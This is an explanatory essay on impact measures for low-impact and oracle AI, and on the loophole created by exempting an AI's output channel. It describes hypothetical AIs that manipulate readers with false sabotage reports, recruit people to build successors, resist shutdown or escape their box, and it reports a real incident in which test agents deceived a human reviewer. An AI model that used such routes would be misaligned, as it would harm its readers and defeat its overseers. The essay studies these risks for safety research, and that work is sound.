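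One possible patch uses an imaginary observer, more intelligent than Alice, who studies everything she produces. Alice is penalized if the observer could work out that Bob's being on or off affected the design. A robot whose program takes no account of Bob, even indirectly, should behave the same way whether he is on or off. The patch shifts the difficulty to predicting what such an observer could work out.

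### A small charge for the output

In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong suggests putting a "dampener" on all or part of the output channel, so that effects through it carry a reduced penalty instead of none. He gives no formula and postpones the idea until he is convinced that the full exemption works. One way to write it is

penalty = R_exempt + κR_full

R_exempt leaves out the effects of the message, R_full counts everything, and κ (kappa) is a small number such as 0.01.

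This fixes the case in which no value of μ worked. In that case, a direct answer had a 90 percent chance of success and an R of 0.95, while seizing every computer in the country was certain to succeed and had an R of 1. With κ at 0.01, the direct answer scores 0.9 − 0.0095μ. The seizure happens outside the channel, so it counts in both terms and scores 1 − 1.01μ. The AI then answers directly at any μ between about 0.1 and 95.

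The AI also has no reason to send the comet coordinates and then break the laser. Breaking it would reduce R_full from about 0.99 to almost zero but raise R_exempt from almost zero to about 0.99, which is penalized a hundred times as heavily.

When two answers do the task equally well, the penalty makes the AI choose the less disruptive one, so it has a reason to leave out hidden messages and needless advice. But the penalty does little to distinguish good effects from bad ones. Coordinates that save everybody already have an R_full of about 0.99, so adding a dust cloud can raise R_full by only 0.01. Even at the highest workable μ, this adds less than 0.01 to the penalty, and the AI would accept the cloud to raise its chance of success by one percentage point.

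### A register that nobody reads for an hour

Another approach lets the penalty expire before anyone reads the answer. In Christiano's version, a random quantum event decides whether the AI's actions have any effect, and the penalty compares the two cases over the next hour. The AI works in a well-insulated box and writes its answer into a small memory register. After thirty minutes, a mechanism destroys everything in the box except the register. After an hour, people take the register out and read it.

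The answer has no foreseeable effect outside the box during that hour, so it needs no exemption. Breaking out of the box within the hour would count fully as impact. If a small machine got out and waited until the hour was over, its later actions would not count, but Christiano thought the AI would find it hard to send one out without some foreseeable effect during the hour.

After the hour, only the size of the register limits the AI's influence. A 40-bit register has about a trillion possible contents, and a one-bit register has two. The AI's goal may extend past the penalty's deadline, and if that goal is to get people to press a reward button, the AI can choose whichever of the trillion contents makes them most likely to press it. Christiano was very sceptical that anyone could prevent it from choosing its answer maliciously. A separate question is whether the impact penalty adds anything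 to the deadline, the small register and the destruction of the box.

### An AI that stops caring when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) applies the deadline to the AI's goal. The AI works in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward it gets in the current one. A human operator shuts herself in a sealed room with the computer and gives it rewards. If she opens the door, the episode ends. The AI can affect the outside world only through her after she leaves, and by then it can gain no more reward from that episode. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside, and the design needs no impact penalty.

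The AI has to learn from experience what its reward depends on, and past episodes might fit a mistaken theory as well as the correct one. For example, an AI that believed its rewards depend on events after the door has opened would have a reason to interfere outside. Cohen and colleagues assume that a theory which also models the outside world needs more memory, so they make the AI prefer theories that need less. They prove that, given their assumptions, the AI eventually settles on a harmless theory, but the proof doesn't cover the early episodes.

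The deadline also does nothing to protect the operator. She gives the rewards, so a wrong answer that pleases her gets as much reward as a right one. She keeps whatever beliefs she forms in the room after she leaves it.

### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the reward for influencing readers. In one of their designs, a random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits for the event the answer predicted and scores the erased answer against what happened. If people read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever it wrote. Its answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it, so it does best to answer every question as though nobody will read the reply.

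Suppose people ask an oracle what a share will cost next month. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy could predict a crash, frighten the shareholders and so make its forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle gains nothing by frightening shareholders, because its forecast earns points only if they never hear of it. In the comet example, an automatic telescope could score the unread coordinates against the comet's actual position.

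The method only works for questions whose answers a machine can score without anyone acting on them, such as "Where will the comet be on Tuesday?" It can't handle "How should we reform the hospitals?" because advice has no results until somebody follows it. For questions that call for advice, the proposal includes a second oracle, which chooses from a short list of possible answers and is rewarded according to the result. This oracle lacks the first one's protection against influencing readers, so its safety depends on the list being too short for it to hide much in its choice.

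An oracle whose score doesn't depend on what readers do has no incentive either to harm them or to avoid harming them. If the most accurate forecast includes the recipe for a poison, the oracle will output the recipe. The random erasures also don't prevent escape, because the oracle could raise its score by taking over the scoring machine, so it still needs a sealed box.

### Measures of what the AI can still do

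An option-based measure might make an exemption unnecessary. It compares what the AI could bring about after an action with what it could bring about after doing nothing, so a change that doesn't affect those options doesn't count as impact.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily the AI can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

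reach(x, y) = max over plans of the average of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the plan takes to reach y, and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

RR(s, s′) = average over y of max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

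Here s is the state after the AI's action and s′ is the baseline state. A state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing.

Older methods measured only whether the AI could return to one particular state. Breaking one vase therefore received the same penalty as breaking a hundred, because the AI could not return in either case. Relative reachability distinguishes the two. Three vases that can each be whole or broken have eight possible states. If γ is 1 and the AI can break vases but not mend them, it can reach all eight while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes four of the eight unreachable, for a score of 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a score of 0.875.

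Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the AI some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses as a gauge. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the AI could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ is the null action, then

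Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Score(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The reward for the real task is r, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale whatever units the auxiliary goals use. Krakovna and colleagues describe attainable utility as roughly a generalisation of their own measure, since an auxiliary goal can be "reach state y". However, attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses.

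Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids, where an agent had to reach a goal square without, for example, pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The auxiliary goals were random, so they carried no information about crates or what the designers wanted, but five of them were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve many others, including the right one.

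### Does a message pass without an exemption?

The chaotic effects of a message mostly don't count toward its measured impact if the designers describe states or goals coarsely enough. A word on a screen changes how the air molecules are arranged a month later, but a goal such as "keep the lights on in this building" is about equally achievable either way. Relative reachability would count these effects if the description of states included every molecule, because the word would make countless exact states unreachable, and the measure counts those losses without subtracting the states that become reachable instead.

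Foreseeable effects are more difficult. The table shows roughly how the two measures would treat four messages from an AI that stays in service afterwards:

| Message | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
| "97 is prime" | almost no penalty | almost no penalty |
| The comet coordinates | almost no penalty | very high penalty |
| "Please don't switch me off", if it works | almost no penalty | high penalty |
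| A lie that the AI could correct tomorrow | low penalty | low penalty |

The comet coordinates pass under relative reachability because an inhabited planet offers far more possibilities than a ruined one, and the measure ignores gains. They fail under attainable utility preservation because it penalizes gains too. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 100 in total if the planet survives and 1 if it does not. The penalty before weighting is the difference, 99, divided by the value if the planet is lost, 1. At a λ of 0.67, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the AI would lose about 66 points by sending the coordinates. If it earns 1 point for the task, it will send an empty message.

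Turner and colleagues decided against counting only losses because an AI that expects to be switched off becomes more able to achieve almost everything if it avoids the shutdown, and there would be no penalty for that gain. On their grid the agent disabled an off-switch, but a message that persuaded the owners not to turn the AI off would have the same effect. A rule that counts only losses therefore allows that message as well as the comet coordinates. A designer who wants to block the message and still get the coordinates still needs an exemption.

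Timing creates a loophole for messages. In its simplest form, attainable utility preservation compares acting now with doing nothing for one step and then acting freely. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can disable its off-switch either now or one step later. Staying on for good is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual γ of 0.996, but the penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1, because the agent could have done it on the next step anyway. Likewise, if the AI could send a message a second later, sending it now barely changes what the AI can attain, however much power the message brings. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing longer forecasts in which the AI does nothing after the first step.

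Another difficulty is that the AI in the comet story switches itself off after answering. On the grids, an agent whose episode has ended can collect no more reward for any goal. If an oracle always shuts down after one reply, all its auxiliary goals are worth zero whatever it writes, so the penalty is the same for every reply. The designers could keep counting rewards after the shutdown. But an AI that is off has no choices left, so the measure would again only compare forecasts of the world with and without the message, which penalizes useful answers.

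### Filan's test cases

AI safety researcher Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* collects situations in which an impact measure should produce a particular behaviour. Two of them adapt the chaotic weather example in Arbital's entry on low impact. In Chaotic Weather, an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building in the ordinary way, or start a new ice age, which cools the building more efficiently and moves the air molecules no further than the ordinary method does. In Chaotic Hurricanes, it can direct hurricanes at industrial countries to stop their greenhouse gas emissions, without raising the total number of hurricanes. In both cases, the AI should cool the building in the ordinary way.

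A measure that tracks the position of every molecule fails the first test, and one that only counts hurricanes fails the second. Option-based measures are more likely to pass both. Even with an auxiliary goal as simple as "stay switched on", ordinary cooling would incur little penalty, because the goal would be about as easy to achieve as if the AI had done nothing. An ice age or the ruin of the industrial countries would threaten the AI's electricity, spare parts and engineers, so the penalty would be high.

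This protection depends on how much the AI needs the things that the hurricanes destroy. If the AI had its own power station and robots to maintain the station, it could wreck the industrial countries without becoming much less able to stay on. The designers would then need auxiliary goals that involve the people in those countries. Choosing auxiliary goals is therefore much the same problem as choosing the variables for a coarse-grained penalty, although the experiments with random goals suggest that it may require less care.

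Two other cases concern what an AI can do with words. In Coercing Impact, an AI would score highest if tiny robots ate the world, but it scores nearly as well for making a tasty sandwich. It could release the robots itself or talk people into building them. Filan wants it to make the sandwich, and reports that it does so under every published method he knows of.

In Supervisor Manipulation, an AI foresees that its supervisor will ask for something drastic tomorrow, such as a new ice age. It could spend the evening manipulating her into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Filan believes that every published method fails this test in its default form. When a reader suggested that methods that compare each step with doing nothing might pass, he disagreed, then withdrew his argument. His verdict on the two option-based measures is therefore less firm than it appears in the post.

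If the AI is held responsible for everything people do after hearing from it, it has a reason to manage them, but if it isn't, it can use them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. Exempting the output channel removes the AI's responsibility for everything people do because of the message.

Giving an answer in parts can be dangerous if the AI has a reason to withhold a later part. In one example, an AI has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant, which will soon start up and leak radiation unless the AI adds the safety features. Adding them makes a large difference compared with doing nothing from that moment, so a measure that penalizes any difference discourages it. An AI that explains in one message how to build something dangerous, and in the next how to build it safely, could likewise have a reason to leave out the second. Relative reachability avoids this fault because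 a warning mostly preserves options.

Filan also doubts Armstrong and Levinstein's view that the election breakfast should count as low impact. He argues that an AI allowed to tip one close outcome is allowed to tip many, and that the combined effect could change things that matter. An oracle that answers questions from millions of people would have far more chances to do this than an AI that cooks breakfast.

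### Harms that leave the AI's options alone

Both option-based measures assess changes in the world by how they affect what the AI can do. Relative reachability penalizes a message that leads a reader to her death, provided the states include whether she is alive. But a message can also lead her to lose her marriage or savings, or to spend a year on a false theory, and these harms may hardly affect what the AI can do. The lie in the table gets a low penalty because the AI could tell the truth tomorrow, even if the reader has acted on the lie by then.

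The AI could exploit this through people. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI able to get around such a measure by building a second agent could instead persuade a human to do its bidding. Suppose a message convinces somebody to devote her life to the AI's main task, but she would refuse any other order. The AI is then no better at its auxiliary goals, so attainable utility preservation may impose no penalty. A coarse-grained penalty would count her actions. Naiff and Goel leave open what a restricted AI, such as an oracle or a language model, could do to get around such measures, and whether anyone could prove that it can't.

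They also suggest having people rate the impact of outputs and training a language model to avoid those with high ratings. They regard ChatGPT's refusals as an early version of this, with the refusal as the null action. This method would apply to the message directly, but the model might learn to write messages whose impact the raters underestimate.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a recent extension of attainable utility preservation, replaces the Q-values with any scoring function the designers choose and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, while the system runs. The adjustment uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that typically tighten a threshold after errors and relax it when there are few. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which a fixed λ doesn't, and designers would not have to guess the right weight in advance. But a limit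 on the long-run rate does not exclude a single catastrophe. The adjustment also depends on somebody recognising an undesirable outcome when it happens, and readers who never discover that a message misled them would not report it.

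## What harm can pass through an exempted output?

Once the output is exempt, the AI can use the people who read it to do what the AI would be penalized for doing itself. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the output "can still be very dangerous". Keeping the message short is one way to reduce the danger.

### How much a short message can do

A message of N bits can be any of 2ᴺ possible messages. With one bit, the AI chooses between YES and NO, and so between the two futures that would follow. Ten bits allow 1,024 choices. A page of English has about 3,000 characters, and each adds roughly one bit because the letters before it make it partly predictable. The AI can therefore choose among about 10⁹⁰³ pages. Some of them contain a working computer program, a plan for a coup, or a letter tailored to one reader.

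A short message can also refer to something long. For example, a few dozen characters can identify a million-line program that is already on the internet.

The protection that a length limit gives can be stated exactly. Suppose a random device picks the message, like the gas in Armstrong's comparison world, and people react as though the AI had written it. The probability that some particular disaster follows is then an average over all 2ᴺ messages. No single message can have a probability more than 2ᴺ times that average, so

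P(disaster | worst message) ≤ 2ᴺ × P(disaster | random message)

If a random ten-bit message would lead to the disaster one time in a billion, the AI can raise the risk to at most about one in a million. With 40 bits and the same one-in-a-billion chance, the upper bound on the risk is more than 1,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit then gives no protection.

Even a very small N doesn't bound the harm, because the random message may already be dangerous. Suppose officers at an early-warning station see what may be incoming missiles, ask an AI whether they are real, and will retaliate if it answers YES. A random one-bit answer would start a war half the time, and an AI with something to gain from a war could make it certain by answering YES.

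At worst, then, a one-bit answer doubles the risk of acting on a coin toss. Some valuable questions are safe by this standard. A laboratory choosing which of two candidate drugs to test on cells could safely toss a coin, yet a good answer might save it years of work. But people would often want to ask a powerful AI about decisions they would never leave to a coin toss.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and letting the oracle send only messages shorter than K. But K depends on the question. It is one bit at the early-warning station and may be far more in the laboratory.

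Short messages that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the builders trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. Each oracle's 32 possible messages are safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the builders can verify the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they start the second, the oracles have nothing to gain by cooperating. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its reward depended on what happened after the last one.

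Armstrong and Levinstein mention a similar risk, that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact even though none of them does alone. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others' outputs, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no further problems remain.

### The one route without a charge

Whether an AI would misuse the message depends on its goal. If its score depends only on whether the comet coordinates are right, it gains nothing by adding to them. But suppose u is 1 if the crew vaporises the comet and 0 if it doesn't, and the crew has a 90 percent chance of success with the coordinates alone. The AI could raise this to 99 percent either by leaving its room to repair the laser or by adding a false report that a rival country is about to sabotage the laser. The false report would make the crew work faster and might start a war.

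Repairing the laser changes the planet's chance of survival by 9 percentage points, so its R is at least 0.09. With μ at 10, the three plans score as follows:

| Plan | u | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the coordinates | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Send them and repair the laser | 0.99 | at least 0.90 | at most 0.09 |
| Send them with the false report | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The AI leaves the laser alone and sends the false report. The builders can't correct this by raising μ, because that only increases the penalty on every other route.

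This can happen even when the goal doesn't mention people's behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read the forecast, a company's profit came to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 on its own earns 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore do best to forecast 10.5. The forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would raise the company's profit by 75 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. For oracles whose answers people do read, they think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome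 makes it likely.

They also model a worst case, in which the oracle values release above everything else and at least one possible output would eventually get it released. Any intelligent oracle would choose that output. The exemption changes this choice slightly, because whatever a released AI does still counts towards R. If a message persuaded people to open the room, they would find a running AI in one world and a machine that never started in the other. Instructions for building a second machine, however, would add nothing to R. An AI with an exempted output and a goal beyond answering would therefore do better to recruit people, or to have them build its successor, than to ask for its own freedom.

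### What text does to people

How much an AI could gain this way depends on how strongly text can influence its readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

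The AIs shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. Members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm shifted it by 6.9. The researchers also recruited 56 debaters, who shifted opinion by 8.3 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

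The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

These results don't amount to control over anybody. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the donation was at most a pound. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. Fading matters less for a decision that people make once and can't reverse, such as where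 to aim a laser. The researchers had also instructed the AIs to persuade, so the experiments measure how well AIs can persuade but not how inclined they are to do it. A goal like the one in the comet example, combined with an exempted output, would give an AI that inclination.

One of the experiments bears directly on message length. The AIs normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These AIs only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that had beaten them. Their effect was still nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted AIs in the same experiment. Cutting each reply by four-fifths had removed an astronomical number of possible messages but less than a third of the persuasion. (The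 experiment can't show how much of that loss came from the shorter replies and how much from the slower ones.)

The most likely explanation for the AIs' advantage is the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. Whether the claims were true had little effect.

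### What advice does to other AIs

The reader of an AI's message may be another AI. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how six recent language models from different developers respond to advice while they carry out a task. Depending on the task, the model had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which spread viruses; pick the best of several offers, one of which was a scam; or choose the one code change out of four that repaired a security flaw. A separate model, GPT-5, acted as adviser. It knew the right answer and could influence the model only through a short written suggestion at each step.

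Without advice, the models solved 71 percent of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and malicious advice lowered it to 31 percent. Models that scored higher on a task without advice did not resist malicious advice significantly better.

The models could often recognise bad advice when asked to. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action on a scale from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models were able to judge the advice but tended to trust it without doing so.

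There were only 24 tasks, four of them on the web, so the exact percentages mean little. The largest drop for any one model, 75 percentage points on the web tasks, is a difference of three tasks. The overall effect is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, at least for tasks of these kinds. The adviser also knew more than the models it advised, as a superintelligent oracle would know more than its readers.

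### When the output is a command

In Armstrong's examples, the AI sends a message over a wire to a person who reads it. A language-model agent acts by writing text, which may be a search query, an email, a payment order or a command to delete a file. Its designers have to decide which of this text counts as output. If they exempt everything the agent writes, the penalty, R, covers little more than the heat from its circuits. If they exempt only its final reply to the user, its commands and emails count towards R, as a robot arm's movements would.

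Exempting only the final reply seems better, but that boundary is hard to maintain when the reply can contain a program. Suppose the user asks for a program, the agent supplies it in its reply, and she runs it without reading it. She would have done the same if the gas had typed it, so its effects are exempt. The program could delete the same files that the agent would have been penalized for deleting with a command. The risk depends on whether somebody checks the text before it takes effect, which can't be determined from the text itself. If the designers count the program's effects, they also penalize useful programs, such as a payroll program that is supposed to change thousands of bank accounts.

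Long sessions create another difficulty because an agent reads the result of each command before it writes the next. In the comparison world, the gas would have to produce, by chance, a whole series of commands that suit the computer's responses. Even for a fixed 100-byte message, the gas was a less plausible source than aliens.

An agent's text can act on real systems and people, as an incident in July 2026 showed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive a person responsible for approving it, but that person refused.

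AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use. It found no evidence of resulting harm, and it can't yet tell how far the agents understood that their actions were real. The agents had no impact penalty, but they acted only by writing text. Nobody had told them to deceive people, and AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

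### Guarding the channel

The exemption doesn't stop builders from protecting the output by other means, such as narrow answer formats, filters and human review.

A narrow format works best when people can read every possible answer in advance. With 5 bits, somebody can read all 32 messages and remove any that contain a plan, a program or an appeal to the reader. This doesn't protect against a wrong answer, since YES and NO would both pass. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists yes-or-no answers among the proposed controls and also considers oracles that are limited to one subject, such as mathematics. A separate program can check a mathematical oracle's formal proofs, so the reader doesn't have to trust the oracle. But the paper warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in such an oracle to manipulate its user.

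Filters can cover longer messages, but an AI looking for a way past a filter is much harder to stop than one that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose that one in a thousand 40-bit messages would do harm and that a filter catches 99.9 percent of those. About 1.1 million of the 1.1 billion harmful messages would still get through, and the AI needs only one. A filter must also recognise harm, which brings back the problem with lists of prohibitions.

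The AISI incident supports human review, since a person stopped the harmful code. But AISI reports that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Readers who aren't looking for errors are bad at noticing them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A reviewer with time and sources would presumably do better, but those readers weren't told to check anything, and neither are most people who consult an AI.

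Robinson and colleagues tried two ways of protecting their models. A warning that the advice might be manipulative raised the success rate under malicious advice by 18 percentage points on average, but by less than one point on the code tasks. The other method keeps the adviser's wording away from the decision. One query extracts the recommended action, another rates that action without seeing the arguments for it, and a third obtains the model's own choice without advice. The model follows the recommendation only if its trust in the adviser, updated from the ratings, exceeds its confidence in its own judgement. On the code tasks, this reduces a paragraph of persuasion to a choice among four options, or two bits.

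This raised the success rate under malicious advice from 31 to 67 percent. Under helpful advice, however, the rate fell from 91 to 74 percent, only about 3 percentage points above the 71 percent that the models achieved with no adviser. When Robinson and colleagues fixed the models' self-confidence at a high value, the models solved 68 percent of the tasks with a malicious adviser and 66 percent with a helpful one, both below the rate with no adviser.

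## Is the exemption principled, or does it empty the guarantee?

If a short format, a filter or a human reviewer has to make the message safe, the exemption itself does not protect readers. Its defenders must show that it draws a sensible boundary and that the guarantee about everything outside that boundary is worth having.

### A route that people chose

People choose and build the AI's output channel, so they can limit how many bits it carries and hold a message for a week before anyone acts on it. They can't do this with a stray radio signal or a machine the AI has built in secret, because they don't know it exists. This is a good reason to treat the output channel differently from these other routes.

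Even with the output exempt, the guarantee still covers every other way the AI could affect the world. In the 2012 argument about the sneeze and the hurricane, one participant proposed comparing the AI's world with one in which the AI is replaced by a trivial program that does nothing for a billion steps and then prints the same answer. If the two worlds match, the AI has done nothing that matters except choose the text. People then need to ask only whether they would be happy to receive this text from a printer. Wedrifid, who had argued against Christiano on other points, said he would be comfortable switching on an oracle of roughly this kind, provided that only he and a few people he trusted could read its answers.

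The exemption doesn't settle whether a long text is safe to receive, which is still a hard question. But Naiff and Goel give a reason to accept a partial solution. They would rather researchers say openly which unsolved problem a proposal depends on than assume that problem away. Armstrong and Levinstein do this when they describe their method as a way to confine the risk to the output.

### Intended effects and side effects

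The exemption also seems to separate effects people asked for, such as the comet's destruction, from effects they didn't, such as secret machinery. Only the effects they didn't ask for count towards the penalty.

The doctrine of double effect, a much older rule in moral philosophy, relies on a similar distinction. Usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, it holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other destroys a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first bombing is wrong and the second may be permissible.

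A low-impact design is strict about side effects and lenient about intended ones, which is the reverse of the doctrine of double effect. The two are still consistent, because the doctrine excuses a side effect only once somebody has judged the end good, and the designers likewise assume that the result they requested is good. But the doctrine also restricts the means, whereas the exemption ignores any means that works through the AI's output. The AI that hurried the laser crew with a false report of sabotage, for example, used the crew's fear as a means. If it also needed a war to get the laser fired, the war would be a means too, and the penalty would still be zero even though the doctrine forbids it.

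The doctrine has other conditions that the exemption lacks. The harm must be proportionate to the good, so a doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. Plausible versions also require people to look for less harmful alternatives, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm. An AI whose output is exempt has no reason to choose the less harmful of two equally effective messages, though the small penalty on the output that Armstrong suggested would give it one.

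Designers could try to exempt only the effects that people intend, however those effects come about. They would then need a clear line between intended and unintended effects, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Someone who stops a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it might claim to have intended only that the man's body block the wheels, and that the death was a regrettable side effect. Hardly anyone would accept this, but it is hard to say exactly how close a harm must be to the means to count as intended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

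People's moral views also influence where they draw the line. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say a result was brought about intentionally if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who diverts a trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. Many would call the worker's death a side effect if he does it to save five people, but they are more inclined to say he intended the death if he does it to save a rare wildflower. An AI that learned the distinction from people's examples would therefore probably also learn some of their moral judgements.

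A wire avoids both difficulties because physics determines whether a signal passed along it. But the wire only roughly matches what people intended, since the false report passes along it just as the coordinates do.

### Does the reader's decision shift responsibility?

Most messages do harm only if somebody acts on them, so a defender of the exemption might hold the reader responsible. In *The Paralysis Argument*, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider a general version of this defence, on which a person doesn't count as doing harm that comes about through somebody else's voluntary act. They grant that it can sound wrong to say that Charles Manson killed his followers' victims, because this suggests that he held the knife. But they think this is a fact about how people talk, with little moral significance.

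MacAskill and Mogensen's main example is an arms trader. A brutal dictatorship wants to buy weapons from the trader and will use them to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, the dictatorship will buy the same weapons from a competitor. MacAskill and Mogensen think the trader should still refuse, even though the dictator makes his own decisions and the civilians will be no better off.

The exemption resembles the trader's excuse that the dictator would have got the weapons from a competitor anyway. The exemption's formula assumes that readers would have got the message anyway, because a gas types it when the AI is off. But the trader's competitor exists and is ready to sell, while the gas has about one chance in a trillion of typing the right 40 bits. If the excuse fails for the trader, it is even weaker for the AI, because without the AI the readers would almost certainly have received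 nothing they could use.

A reader's decision probably shifts some responsibility to her when she understands what she is deciding. An engineer who reads an honest account of a plan's risks and goes ahead is largely responsible for the outcome, while a crew that hurries because of a false report is much less responsible. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, places many such cases between clearly doing harm and clearly being too remote from it. She cites one argument that the first agent keeps at least some of the responsibility.

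For the designers, though, responsibility is secondary. They want a low-impact AI so that the war doesn't happen, and if it does, it is little comfort that the crew was partly to blame.

### "Feels like cheating"

Armstrong admitted that an output channel "feels like cheating", but whether the exemption is cheating depends on what the designers promise. A company that promised to halve its emissions would be cheating if it left its largest factory out of the count, unless it had said from the start that the promise covered only its other sites. Armstrong claimed only "no back channels" in *Reduced impact AI*, so the exemption is honest there. It becomes misleading if somebody calls the machine low-impact without that qualification.

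Arbital raises a more serious objection, which applies even when everybody understands the exemption. In the earlier example of the AI that has to paint all cars pink, the designers exempt everything that follows from the completed task, so that the AI won't try to stop people from noticing the new colour. The AI could then use paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. Anything the machines did after the cars were pink, including eating bystanders, would be exempt because it followed from the completed task.

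The obvious repair, exempting the good consequences and counting the bad ones, requires the AI to tell them apart. If the designers could teach it that, they could simply tell it to avoid bad effects, and they wouldn't need a measure of impact. The AI can't judge whether a consequence is good or bad by its size. The goal described on Arbital is to allow the consequences of a cure for cancer, including a fall in hospitals' incomes and a rise in the world's population, but to prevent a leak of radioactivity from a single power plant, which would change far less.

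Arbital also discusses a repair that avoids value judgements, in which the AI could cause whatever most ways of completing the task would cause. Nearly all ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, so that effect would be allowed, while very few lead to paint that replicates. Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for an announcement of success is similar, because it compares the AI's success with the kind of success that people might have had by luck.

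The ways of painting a car are hard to count. There could be an enormous number of designs for self-replicating paint that differ by a few molecules, and if each counts separately, they might well outnumber the ordinary paints. A designer can group them all as one way of painting a car, but she then needs a rule for grouping. Arbital raises another doubt, which is that people who tell an AI to shut down a nuclear plant want as little radioactivity as possible to escape and would not be satisfied with the typical amount.

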